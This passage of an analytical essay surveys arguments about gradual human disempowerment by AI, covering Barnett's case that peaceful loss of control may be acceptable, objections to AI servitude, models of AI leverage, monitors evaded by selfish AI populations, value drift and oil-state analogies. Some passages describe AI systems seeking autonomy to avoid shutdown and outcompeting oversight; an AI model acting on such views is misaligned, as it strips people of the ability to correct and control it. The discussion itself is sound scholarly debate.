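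This suggests that resistance is strongest while institutions still need people. The earlier formula can show why timing matters, again with invented figures. Suppose all three systems decline together, and resistance reduces the yearly loss by 7% × *L*, so people fight harder the more they have lost. The yearly loss falls to zero when *L* reaches one half, so people keep half their influence. But if resistance also depends on how much influence people have left, the reduction becomes 7% × *L* × (1 − *L*). This smaller reduction never fully offsets the loss, so the decline continues.

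If resistance were about twice as strong, at 15% instead of 7%, the decline would stop once people had lost about 12% of their influence. The same resistance would fail if it began only after they had lost more than about 54%. Jedlička accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment much like the kind he criticises, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

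## The case that losing control is acceptable if people live well

Jedlička expects many people to resist disempowerment, but Matthew Barnett doubts that they would always be right to do so. In a January 2025 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view.

Barnett's main example is the aristocracy, which lost influence as industry grew. Few people now consider this a tragedy. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing, and most other people gained. He thinks the same could happen to humans if AI systems with their own goals came to hold most of the power. He objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but not to their acquiring it through trade and law.

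Retirees earn no wages and live on savings, investments and state benefits. People in this future might also earn no wages, and Barnett expects them to support themselves in a similar way through the land, businesses and shares they own, provided that the law continues to protect their property.

His case is most persuasive to someone who has little power today. A retired bus driver might have a good house, a generous income and a cure for the heart disease that killed her father. She would have no influence over the AI-run companies that produce nearly everything, but she had none over large companies when she drove a bus.

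### Three claims that need separate support

Barnett's argument combines three claims, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

One argument is that people could be better off in absolute terms. This is an economic prediction, and at most it shows that people could lose power without becoming poorer. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer AI systems that could do almost everything better. Barnett answered that people could trade their property. That covers people who own property, but the rest would depend on governments, relatives or charity.

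Another claim is that AI systems may have interests that count morally. Barnett considers the boundary between biological and silicon minds arbitrary and thinks the boundary between sentient and non-sentient minds matters more. He compares AI systems to children, whose parents let them grow up and pursue their own goals as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he suggests that people who expect little value from a future run by unaligned AI are often picturing a stereotypical AI that wants only paperclips.

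Nobody knows whether any AI system is or will be sentient. If the systems that gained power felt nothing, nobody would benefit from people's loss of control, except perhaps other people. When someone online proposed that humans could widen their moral circle so that they minded sharing control less, Duvenaud asked, "can I have all your stuff?" By the same reasoning, the commenter could learn to care about Duvenaud and mind the loss less. This is a fair reply to anyone who would adopt new values just to feel better about losing control, but not to someone who already believes that AI systems have interests.

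The claim about AI interests can also undermine the claim about human comfort. An impartial observer might decide that the bus driver's house and garden would do more good as a site for computers running a million digital minds. Duvenaud told Wiblin that a machine civilisation might come to see a human family's acre of land as "criminally decadent" for this reason. Barnett wants the law to protect each person's autonomy and property, but impartial concern for everyone's welfare might not justify such a law.

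The remaining claim, implied by the aristocracy comparison, is that no group is owed lasting dominance. This seems right, but people with no right to rule others can still have a right to a share in governing themselves. A duke who loses his special privileges but keeps an ordinary vote has little to complain about. If he also lost the vote, he would have the same complaint as anyone else denied one.

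### What happened to the aristocrats

Duvenaud draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He told Wiblin that before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet somehow missed out on most of the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings who had held absolute power became figureheads. He thinks the human owners of a machine economy could likewise keep their titles but lose control of what they own, though he calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of his account.

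In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano described what losing control might be like. He imagined a person who is very rich on paper and gives orders to subordinates, but nothing ever seems to happen. The person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

The historical record gives each side some support, since how well aristocrats did depended a good deal on what they happened to own. For much of the nineteenth century, many landowners grew richer, especially those who owned coal or land under a growing town. The Grosvenor family, whose London estate includes much of Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in Britain. But from the late 1870s, cheap grain from North America pushed down farm rents, and from 1894 the government taxed large inheritances more heavily. Many families sold their land.

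Barnett's retirees might do better than the unlucky landowners, because a modern saver can buy small stakes in thousands of companies through one fund. This would help only if the companies that grew fastest sold shares to the public and paid their shareholders.

The aristocrats lost their political privileges but remained citizens. In 1911, Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws, and in 1999 it removed all but 92 of the hereditary peers. The 1999 law also let the peers it removed vote and stand in elections to the House of Commons, which they could not do as members of the Lords. Viscount Thurso lost his seat in the Lords that year and won one in the Commons in 2001.

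Economic growth, which can make a group richer while its share of power shrinks, is the part of the comparison most likely to apply to AI. Other parts apply less well. Dukes lost power to people who needed the same food, clean air and protection from crime, so many of the laws those people made for themselves were good for dukes too. The dukes' children could also become bankers or marry into industrial families. AI systems would not share people's bodily needs, and people might have no way to join them unless technology could enhance human minds enough.

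The most important difference is that the decline of the aristocracy helped give a say in government to people who'd had none, which is why many people welcome it. The disempowerment Barnett defends would take that say away from their descendants, even if elections continued. Someone who values democracy can therefore be glad that the aristocracy declined and still oppose this disempowerment.

### Hanson, Sutton and the objection to servitude

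A related argument is that people shouldn't do whatever it takes to make human values prevail, and in particular shouldn't keep AI systems in permanent servitude for that purpose. Christiano has described this argument as close to the views of the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, though their own statements match it only in part.

In a debate that Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson tells Katja Grace that human values have already changed a great deal on subjects such as family, work and religion, and would keep changing without AI. Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson has also asked people who fear AI what they expected of their other descendants, and whether they had planned to control those descendants' values.

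In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson asks what people would look for in a country to retire to. He suggests they would want neighbors they liked, low prices and protection from theft and violence, and would probably pay little attention to how residents answered a survey about values. He concludes that sharing good laws with future robots matters more than sharing values with them. His argument implies that people may not need to control what AI systems value, but not that trying to would be wrong. It assumes that the laws hold. A retiree who dislikes one country can also move to another, but people might have nowhere to go if AI systems ran every country.

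The speed of change matters too. People have rarely lived to see their descendants replace most of their values. If AI compressed a thousand years of change into ten, those who objected would have to live with the result.

Sutton thinks AI systems or enhanced humans will inevitably succeed present humans. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. These are reasons to expect succession, but they don't show that it would be good, and Sutton accepts that it could go well or badly.

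His moral argument is that people should avoid "entitlement", the feeling that things should always go well for them because they were here first. Most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments, and he recommends concentrating on things they can control, such as their families. But he also says that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that succession will happen whatever people want, since it would then happen to many who never agreed to it.

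As for servitude, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton warned in a talk against restraining AI agents to an inferior status. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that people who create AI systems that merit moral consideration will find it extremely hard to avoid both mistreating those systems and being endangered by them. The precautions that make such a system safe can themselves wrong it. In the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Patel said that reading and modifying other humans' minds so precisely would be "beyond totalitarian".

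Christiano shares much of this concern. He thinks there is a significant chance that mistreating AI systems will eventually become very serious. The future he dislikes most is one where companies accept that their systems are people and still make money from their forced labour. But he doesn't conclude that people should hand over control. He says that if someone proposed creating a trillion people who would want to revolt, the sensible response would be not to create them. He would rather developers stopped building such systems until they understand what they are making.

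The objection to servitude is therefore a strong reason not to create minds and then own them, but a weaker reason to let them run everything. Once such minds exist, people would owe them something, possibly including a good deal of freedom. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that the first unaligned agents will be too weak to take over the world, and will probably seek some form of autonomy because humans can modify them or shut them down at any time. But an agent can own property and refuse work without ruling anyone. In Bales's terms, people could give AI systems more power to do things without giving them power over humans.

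### Whether a comfortable life is enough

Even if Barnett's hopes come true and the bus driver lives very well, she might still want a say in how her society is run, if only to protect what she has. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a person's interests are secure only if that person is able and willing to stand up for them. The economist Amartya Sen later observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, which he attributed partly to governments' fear of losing elections.

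This reason treats agency as a means to an end, so a sufficiently reliable guardian could make it unnecessary. Parents, for example, look after babies, who can't vote. If AI systems looked after the bus driver just as reliably, she would need another reason to want a say.

Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), tests whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel. He imagines a machine that could give someone any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They would believe it was all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they were.

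The standard reply is that people may refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in such a machine, and then asking whether they would want to leave. Nearly half chose to stay. If contact with reality were all that mattered to them, almost everyone should have left, so the original thought experiment seems to overstate how much people value that contact. But about half chose to leave, so many of them apparently cared about something besides how their lives would feel.

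The experience machine shows that comfort may not be enough for a good life, but it doesn't show that a good life requires political power. Unlike someone in the machine, the bus driver can bring up her grandchildren, learn the violin and make real friends, much as Nesov expects people to do with very few resources.

Nozick's less famous *result machine* is closer to her situation. It produces in the real world any result a person wants to bring about. He thought people would not want this machine to replace them either, and that the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us". If a town's AI system builds the library that residents would have built, they get the same library but lose the chance to argue over the plans and raise the money.

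How much this loss matters depends on what is left for people to do. *Varieties of Doom* imagines a benevolent superior who has mastered every skill, and suggests that people living beside him would be left "wallowing in our own inferiority", perhaps without anyone who wanted their company. Chess is a counterexample, at least for games. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and millions of people still play because they enjoy the game and want to beat one another. A town council may be different, because people join one partly to make decisions that affect others, and they might soon stop attending if they knew that an AI would decide everything.

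### The kindly master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, explains what might be wrong even with a life full of worthwhile activity. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master happens to be kind and never interferes. Pettit says the slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere whenever he chose and the slave could not stop him. On this view, freedom requires that nobody else has the power to interfere at will. Bales's account of domination rests on a similar idea.

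The master's power also changes how the slave behaves. The slave has to watch the master's moods and may flatter him to stay in favour. The bus driver might similarly avoid criticising the AI systems that pay her income, even if none has ever threatened her.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master is almost certain never to interfere, the slave is almost as free as if he had no master. On their view, an AI system that is extremely reliably disposed to leave people alone would take away very little of their freedom.

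Even so, if a master has a 1% chance of starting to interfere in any given year, the chance that he does so within 70 years is about 50% (1 − 0.99⁷⁰). A permanent loss of control would affect many generations, so the disposition would have to be very reliable.

Barnett's reply is much like his point about retired people's savings. The law already protects each of us from a far more powerful society, and he thinks it could protect people from AI systems too.

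Pettit answers the problem of society's power by arguing that citizens should control the law together, as equals. Each can vote, protest and go to court, so the law doesn't simply express somebody else's will. Actual democracies fall well short of this ideal, but a disempowered population would have lost even an imperfect share of control over the law. People might have generous and very secure legal rights, but only because AI systems chose to maintain them.

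The British king lives very well with little political power. By convention he approves every bill that Parliament passes, and Parliament could abolish his position. Few people feel sorry for him, partly because the monarchy gave up power over other people, who now govern themselves. If AI systems controlled both Parliament and the monarchy, everyone would depend on someone else's goodwill, as the king does now.

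### Being able to correct mistakes

A population might also be wrong about what is good for it and need to change course after finding out. Christiano told Filan that a society that develops in a bad direction may end up happy with the result because its values changed along the way. There is no one outside the society to notice the mistake and let it try again.

Christiano and Duvenaud would keep humans in charge for now, though neither rules out a future that belongs mainly to other minds. People who gave up control too early might be unable to take it back, but Duvenaud told Wiblin that those who kept it could still decide to create an amazing machine civilisation if they came to want one.

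Waiting can be better even for someone who is optimistic about AI, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a future run by humans is worth 80 units, while a future run by AI has an 80% chance of being worth 120 and a 20% chance of being worth 20, for an average of 100. Handing over control at once is then better than never doing so. But if people could first find out whether the AI future would be the good one, and hand over control only if it was, the average would be 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112.

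Waiting is worth it here as long as the delay loses less than 12 units of value. The delay would do real harm if people died of diseases that AI systems could have cured. Christiano hopes to avoid much of this harm by separating the decision to use AI from the choice of successors, so that people can use AI for research and other work without choosing their successors at the same time.

The calculation also assumes that people would use the time well. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that if humans hand decisions to AI systems, they should choose systems that reflect carefully on morality and act on what they conclude, even when it differs from current practice. The essay expresses strong concern that AI systems might instead lock in this century's moral beliefs. Humans often take a long time to correct moral errors, as they did with slavery, and a reflective AI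 might do it faster.

But if the AI's moral reflection went wrong, people who had given up control could not overrule it. Someone who takes the danger of moral error seriously therefore has reason both to listen to such systems and to keep the power to reject their recommendations.

The bus driver could still decide that politics never did much for her and that she would rather have the house, the income and the cure. Christiano told Patel that he would consider it a legitimate position if most people wanted machines to replace them, but that most people are nowhere near wanting this, and neither he nor an AI company should decide it for them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people could try to plan for a good future they don't control, but that this looks "super hard". He thinks the chances are especially bad if they lose control unintentionally.

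## Whether survival can stay secure after control is lost

The retired bus driver who accepts a house, an income and a cure in place of a say in politics also makes that trade for her grandchildren and later generations. None of them could do much if the AI systems in charge stopped providing these things. Whether the bargain is good therefore depends on how long a survival floor lasts when the people it protects cannot enforce it.

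Even a small yearly risk adds up over such long periods. Suppose, for illustration, that the protection has a 0.1% chance of ending each year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for a century and 37% for a thousand years.

This assumes the annual risk stays the same. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the protection would have about an 82% chance of never ending. If it doubled every century instead, the protection would have about a 4% chance of lasting five centuries. Much of the disagreement about survival after a loss of control is about whether the risk would rise or fall.

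### Nesov's condition

Nesov thinks the risk could fall to almost nothing. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that a minimal concern for humanity would persist indefinitely if AI systems were competent and coordinated enough to prevent unintended changes in their own and their descendants' values.

AI systems would have their own reason to try to keep their successors' goals the same. An AI that builds a successor with slightly different goals may lose everything it wants, including things that have nothing to do with people. Humanity would benefit from precautions the AI took for its own sake. An AI can also copy software exactly and test a successor against the original, which no human parent can do with a child.

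Nesov thinks this caution might begin early. The first AI systems able to develop technology without human help might realise that they didn't know how to build a much more intelligent system that would respect anyone's interests, including their own. Influential groups of them might then enforce a long pause on building one. A commenter thought this unlikely because it assumes AI systems would be attached to their present values, as many humans are. An AI might instead be happy to adopt whatever values a smarter successor held.

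The condition is hard to meet, because one careful AI preserving its own values does little good if careless systems end up with most of the resources. Nesov also refers only to *unintended* drift. An AI that concluded after long reflection that people's wishes didn't matter, as Habryka expects, would have changed its values on purpose. Nesov doesn't say how likely AI systems are to meet the condition.

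### Law and property

People might not have to rely on AI systems' concern for them if those systems needed the law themselves. AI-run companies that bought chips and electricity from one another would want courts to enforce their contracts and registers to record what they owned. A pensioner's shares would appear in the same registers. Barnett expects AI systems to leave such property alone because taking it would set a precedent they would not want.

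However, societies that depend on property law have made exceptions to it. The Cherokee held land in Georgia under treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia gave the land away by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers drove the Cherokee out. Settlers continued to buy and sell land under ordinary property law. An exception like this requires a clear way to tell its victims from everyone else, and AI systems could easily tell humans from themselves.

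*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, an essay aimed at people who hope that shares in AI companies will keep them safe, imagines an economy in which machines do all the work and a small group of shareholders collects the profits. In this scenario, a government at war wants the shareholders' factories, and they have no army and no work to withhold. Governments usually have a reason not to confiscate property, because people invest and work less if they expect to lose the results. The essay argues that AI workers would carry on under the new owner. That removes one reason for restraint, but a government might still have others, such as voters or independent courts, so the essay's case depends on those having already stopped restraining it.

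A dominant AI could also spare people out of self-interest. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI so strong that resisting it is never worthwhile. Taking too much from people this year reduces what they produce next year, which matters greatly to an AI that expects to exist for a very long time. If there are several such AIs and people can move between them, the AIs might compete for people by offering to take less.

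For example, suppose people produce 100 units a year, and the AI can either take everything once, after which they starve, or take 30 units every year (the figures are invented). If it values each year's units 5% less than the previous year's, the yearly payments are worth about 600 units, compared with 100 for taking everything, so it lets people live. But if it could get 40 units a year by covering the same land with solar panels, it would gain more by removing the people. The value it places on future years, which protected people in the first case, would then increase its gain from removing them.

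Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a more general condition. Let *x* be the share of resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. Let *d* be the share of the AI's output that it would lose without human help, and *c* the damage people could do if the two sides fell out, as a share of what the AI can produce. An AI that doesn't care about people has a reason to leave them enough only if

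*x* < *d* + *c*.

Suppose people need 5% of the AI's output. At first, the AI would lose 40% of its output without them, so they have plenty of leverage. Later, machines maintain the power stations and chip factories, and *d*, the share of output that depends on people, falls to 1%. People can still destroy 10 units of output, but the AI's economy has grown from 100 units to 10,000, so *c*, the share they can destroy, has fallen from 10% to 0.1%. The total is now 1.1%, and the AI would gain by giving people less than they need.

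The model measures whether people live as well as before, so they could fall below its threshold and still survive. It also assumes, rather than shows, that AI will come to need people less. But Mohseni identifies a weakness in relying on law. Once people have lost their leverage, somebody else has to enforce the laws that protect them. If an AI does so, Mohseni argues, people depend on what that AI cares about.

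### Competition

AI systems that spent resources on people might grow more slowly than systems that didn't. In Mohseni's model, each type of system grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. Systems that leave people nothing therefore spread, unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share of resources that other systems leave for people.

Suppose the generous systems leave people 1% of their resources. Monitors catch 10% of the selfish ones and confiscate half of what they own. The average penalty is 5%, more than the 1% that selfish systems save, so they die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch a smaller share of selfish systems as those systems spread. Once selfish systems make up more than 80% of the population, the average penalty falls below 1% and they take over.

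How quickly an AI system falls behind its competitors by supporting people depends on how much it gives them. Take two systems of equal size that would both grow by 10% a year. If one gives people 1% of what it would otherwise invest, it grows by 9.9% a year instead. Its share of their combined resources falls to 48% after a century and 29% after a thousand years. If it gives only a billionth, its share takes a billion years to fall to 48%. (Nothing could grow by 10% a year for that long, but the comparison shows how small the disadvantage is.) Competition therefore seriously threatens generous support but barely threatens support that takes a tiny share of a system's resources.

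Supporting people would take that small a share of resources only in comparison with the billions of galaxies that AI systems might eventually reach. At first they would have little besides the Earth, where farming takes up nearly half of the habitable land. A system that left the farms alone while its rivals built on them could give up a large share of the available resources. Greenblatt worries about this kind of race. If people survived that period, the danger from competition would probably decline.

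The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested that AI systems would keep one another in check indefinitely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz doubts that this would keep humans alive. He argues that checks and balances among humans don't keep monkeys alive. Monkeys survive because many people want them to and have the means to act on that wish. If AI systems competed fiercely, none of them would be in charge, so none could decide to spare humanity.

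This is a good answer to Cowen, but the example also shows that a competitive society can protect creatures it doesn't need. It doesn't protect them very well, though. More than half of all primate species are at risk of extinction, largely because people clear forests for farms and other uses.

### Value drift

Once people have handed over power to AI systems, they can no longer correct a slight difference between the systems' values and their own. The difference may grow as each generation of systems designs the next, much as a nonprofit's values can drift when its recruits hire later recruits.

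These generations could be short. If each one kept 99.9% of the previous generation's concern for people, 37% would remain after a thousand generations, or 83 years with a new generation every month. At that rate, if the systems began by devoting a thousandth of all resources to people, that share would take about 1,150 years to shrink to a billionth, so gradual weakening alone might leave people safe for a long time. A change in what the systems care about could be more dangerous. They might remain just as generous but come to prefer digital minds descended from humans to the humans themselves.

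*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains why drift might favor helpfulness. Copies of one AI model share software and equipment, so a single fault can disable many of them together. If people then restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems are more likely to survive.

An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose such a failure happens once every 20 years. A family of AI systems that ignores people grows by 10% in each of the other 19 years, but nobody restores it after the failure and only 1% of it survives, so it ends the period at about 6% of its original size. A family that helps people grows by only 8% a year, but people restore half of it, so it more than doubles. If both families could instead repair themselves and 80% of each survived, the one that ignores people would grow almost fivefold and the one that helps them about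 three and a half times.

In Lo and Zhao's model, helpfulness can therefore disappear as AI systems learn to recover without people. It can also disappear because a growing AI population leaves too little human help for each system, or because people leave others with the burden of checking which systems deserve help. Good behaviour that developers establish through control can erode once that control ends. Even if selection still favours some helpfulness, it may not be enough to stop the human population from shrinking.

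In the model, AI systems that cannot repair themselves cannot drive the human population to zero, because they weaken as it shrinks. But the model assumes that self-directed AI activity harms people and that AI's influence grows as AI systems become more numerous relative to humans. It shows how drift could lead to extinction under those assumptions, but gives little guidance on how likely that is.

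*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that living things evolved a drive to acquire resources because they had to compete for them, whereas AI systems spread by being useful to people. This selection favours submissive, even flattering, systems and gives them no wish to dominate. The argument is plausible as long as customers and developers decide which systems spread. It may mean that AI systems would start with some goodwill, as Nesov's condition requires, but it doesn't show that the goodwill would last after people stopped making those decisions.

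### The price of staying alive

People could also die because they could no longer afford what they need to live. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible form of absolute disempowerment in which AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities too expensive even as the economy produces more overall.

In an invented example, a family earns $30,000 a year and spends $10,000 of it on food, heating and rent. Economic growth raises its income to $150,000, and films, software and medical advice become almost free. But data centres and automated factories compete for the land and electricity needed for food, heating and housing, so these necessities now cost 20 times as much. The family would need $200,000 a year for them, which is more than it earns. Kulveit and colleagues note that people in this position might still have plenty of entertainment. They add that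 companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because other customers would be more profitable.

Nobody in this example has to want anyone dead or break a law. Each purchase of a field raises food prices very slightly, so a survival floor applied to each purchase separately would allow all of them, as it allowed the 300 handovers of jobs to AI.

Mohseni mentions American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Their owners didn't dislike them but had no reason to keep feeding and breeding so many animals that did no work. Unlike a horse, a farmer can own land, gain when its price rises, and refuse to sell it, so tenants and people on fixed incomes would be in danger first. Governments could protect them by reserving farmland or by linking benefits to the price of food and energy.

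That protection would last only as long as the laws behind it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered the possibility that AI could make necessities unaffordable and leave humans too weak to defend their property rights.

Economic growth might solve the problem by making people very cheap to support. Mohseni accepts that growth would reduce the share of the economy people need, and that an AI could leave them alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But people will always need some food and energy, while an AI with an open-ended goal could use any amount of land or energy. The pressure on farmland might ease once AI systems could build away from Earth, because nearly all of the Sun's energy misses the planet. Until then, people would have to be able to afford food.

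### Why rulers have kept people alive

Governments have seized property, abolished rights and organised genocide, but they have always needed people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence left people some influence over even the worst regimes, and that it eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. A dictator who starved the soldiers' families could lose the army.

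These limits have allowed mass death. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people, and the Communist Party stayed in power. The party did retreat from the policies that had caused the famine, partly because it needed harvests and people to bring them in. A government whose machines did the farming and fighting would have been under less pressure to change course.

Mowshowitz concludes that humans would probably not survive long after disempowerment, because most people could not produce enough to justify the resources needed to keep them alive, and they would be unable to rebel. He distinguishes the point of no return from the later point at which people die. In early 2025, he found the AI researcher Davidad's estimate plausible: humanity could pass the point of no return within one to five years, and people could die within 10 to 20, partly because robotics is difficult.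 On this view, people would survive the interval largely because machines could not yet do all the physical work.

Mowshowitz's argument shows that there may be nothing to force AI systems to keep people alive. It doesn't rule out that they would choose to, and Nesov's case requires only a slight preference for doing so. The two also describe different societies. Nesov's AI systems are coordinated enough to preserve their values, while Mowshowitz's are under too much competitive pressure to act on a slight preference. Both could be right about the society they describe, and an AI civilisation could begin like Mowshowitz's and become more like Nesov's. People would then have to survive the first stage to benefit from the second.

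### States that live on oil

Oil states, which depend less on their citizens' taxes than other governments do, offer a partial test of how much that need protects people.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether oil makes governments less democratic. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its oil and other fuel exports as a share of its economy. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic five years later, after allowing for differences in income, religion, previous level of democracy and membership of a group of mostly rich countries. Oil dependence as high as Kuwait's or Angola's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

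The effect also appeared outside the Middle East. Exports of food and other crops did not reduce democracy, perhaps because farming employs more people and less of the money goes to the government. But when Ross used a method that compares each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

In a 2007 working draft, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo studied changes within countries. They followed oil producers from before they depended on oil, in Mexico's case from 1821, and compared them with similar countries that had little or no oil, such as Colombia for Venezuela. They found that dependence on oil or minerals had no effect on democracy. In their view, earlier studies had in effect assumed that Venezuela would have developed like Denmark without oil. However, their main case studies excluded Saudi Arabia and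 Kuwait, which were major producers before independence and so had no earlier period to compare.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data from a later, published version of that work. They agreed that oil had no clear effect before the 1970s, while foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then governments took over the industry, and after 1980 countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Ross was defending his own earlier finding. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. The question remains open, but the timing Andersen and Ross report is what the theory predicts, because the effect appears when the money starts going to governments.

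These studies measure political influence, and people can live well without it. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have little power over their rulers, but they pay no personal income tax, receive free or heavily subsidised health care, and live about as long as people in other rich countries. Ross cites research showing that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants who had once influenced them. In 2024, Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years and Qatar abolished elections to its advisory council after a referendum, but both governments kept providing for their citizens.

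This is some evidence that comfort can outlast political influence. But in Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family very rich while much of the population stayed poor. Citizens' welfare depends more on what their rulers want and fear when the government doesn't need their taxes.

The Gulf states still need human labour, and foreigners do most of it. Migrant workers on building sites have far fewer rights than citizens, even though the economy would stop without them. In Mohseni's model, which offers an explanation, groups of people who can sell an AI the same help undercut one another, so none gains from being needed. A Gulf employer can likewise replace one migrant worker with another. Being needed therefore protects people only if they are hard to replace or can act together.

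Citizens are harder to replace because rulers need their loyalty. Citizens staff the armed forces, the police and the ministries, and they could revolt. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. AI systems that ran their own security forces would have no such reason to pay. Gulf rulers also share a religion, and sometimes family ties, with the people they govern.

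The record is also short. The six Gulf monarchies have lived largely on oil and gas for about 50 years each, or 300 years combined. Suppose we leave aside Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990 and 1991 and count no failures. If each country's risk of failure had been 0.1% a year, the chance of seeing no failures would have been about 74%, and even at 1% a year it would have been about 5%. So 50 years without a failure cannot distinguish protection that would probably last a century from protection that would last thousands of years.

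## Whether human agency can be defined and measured well enough to protect

After Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, it was easy to check that Kuwaiti citizens were still alive but harder to say how much agency they had lost. They could still choose their careers and move abroad, but they could no longer vote out a member of parliament who ignored them. Most of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, who had no vote to lose. Sensible people could call the loss slight or severe, depending on which choices and which residents they counted.

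A limit on what AI systems may do works best if everyone agrees on when a system has crossed it. A limit that protects human survival comes close to meeting that standard. If one that protects human agency can't, developers and governments may end up protecting only people's lives, because that is the limit they know how to describe.

### Why survival is the clearer standard

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction as the point at which no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A catastrophe that killed billions would not qualify while anyone was left, even if the survivors could no longer have children. The definition's boundaries are disputed, since Nesov would count some successors as a future for humanity and Greenblatt would not. But people rarely face such cases, while disputes about agency are common in everyday life, such as when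 a parent overrules a teenager.

Survival also has wide support. Rival governments could sign a treaty against human extinction without agreeing on whether either of them represents its people. And one person's survival rarely requires another's death, whereas gaining political power often leaves someone else with less.

Only the outcome is this clear, though. A survival floor limits the *probability* of that outcome, which nobody can observe. Suppose a company says its plan carries a 0.4% risk of extinction and an auditor says 3%. If everyone is alive a year later, either estimate could still be right, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check. People usually lose agency gradually, so they can notice that appeals have stopped succeeding and try to respond. Agency is harder to define than survival, but someone monitoring it would have far more evidence.

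### Low influence and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0, for no meaningful influence, and 1, for strong and effective influence. They say the scale only shows which direction is better, and that they have not calibrated it or set a threshold. The scale also does not specify how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could describe a country where everyone has a modest say, or one where half the people decide everything.

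More usefully, they separate this number from the probability that people will avoid losing their agency permanently, given some hazardous process. Two hypothetical countries, with invented figures, show the difference. In one, generals have taken over during an emergency. Influence has fallen to 0.2, but the courts, parties and skilled officials are still there, and the chance of avoiding permanent loss is 95%. In the other, people still get their way on most questions and score 0.8, but they are handing their institutions to AI systems that nobody could replace, and the chance is only 40%. Judged by current influence alone, the first country looks worse off, although the second is more likely to lose its agency permanently.

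Neither number can establish that a loss is permanent. Spain held no free national elections between 1936 and 1977, and an observer in 1970 might have concluded that they would never return. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a claim of permanence needs evidence about why people could not recover, not just a long wait. This makes permanent disempowerment very hard to confirm, but a safeguard would have to act long before anyone could do so.

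### Control as setting and resetting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Similarly, people who want to be fed do not control whether they are fed if their rulers would feed them anyway.

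Under this definition, whoever sets the goals can be one person or a group with some way of reaching decisions. Chin and colleagues list four requirements, which a town that wants to prevent floods can illustrate:

- The residents must be able to set the goal and later change it, for instance by deciding to let a meadow flood.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, such as river gauges, a council and pumps.
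- The pumps and crews must be able to cope with the floods that actually occur.
- The people and machines that do the work must pursue goals that fit the town's. A contractor who is paid by the hour of pumping might not.

A town that uses an AI to run its pumps needs to be able to change what it asks for and get the new result. It doesn't need to understand the AI or control it directly. The town could also lose control without the AI gaining any, for example if a faulty system broke the pumps.

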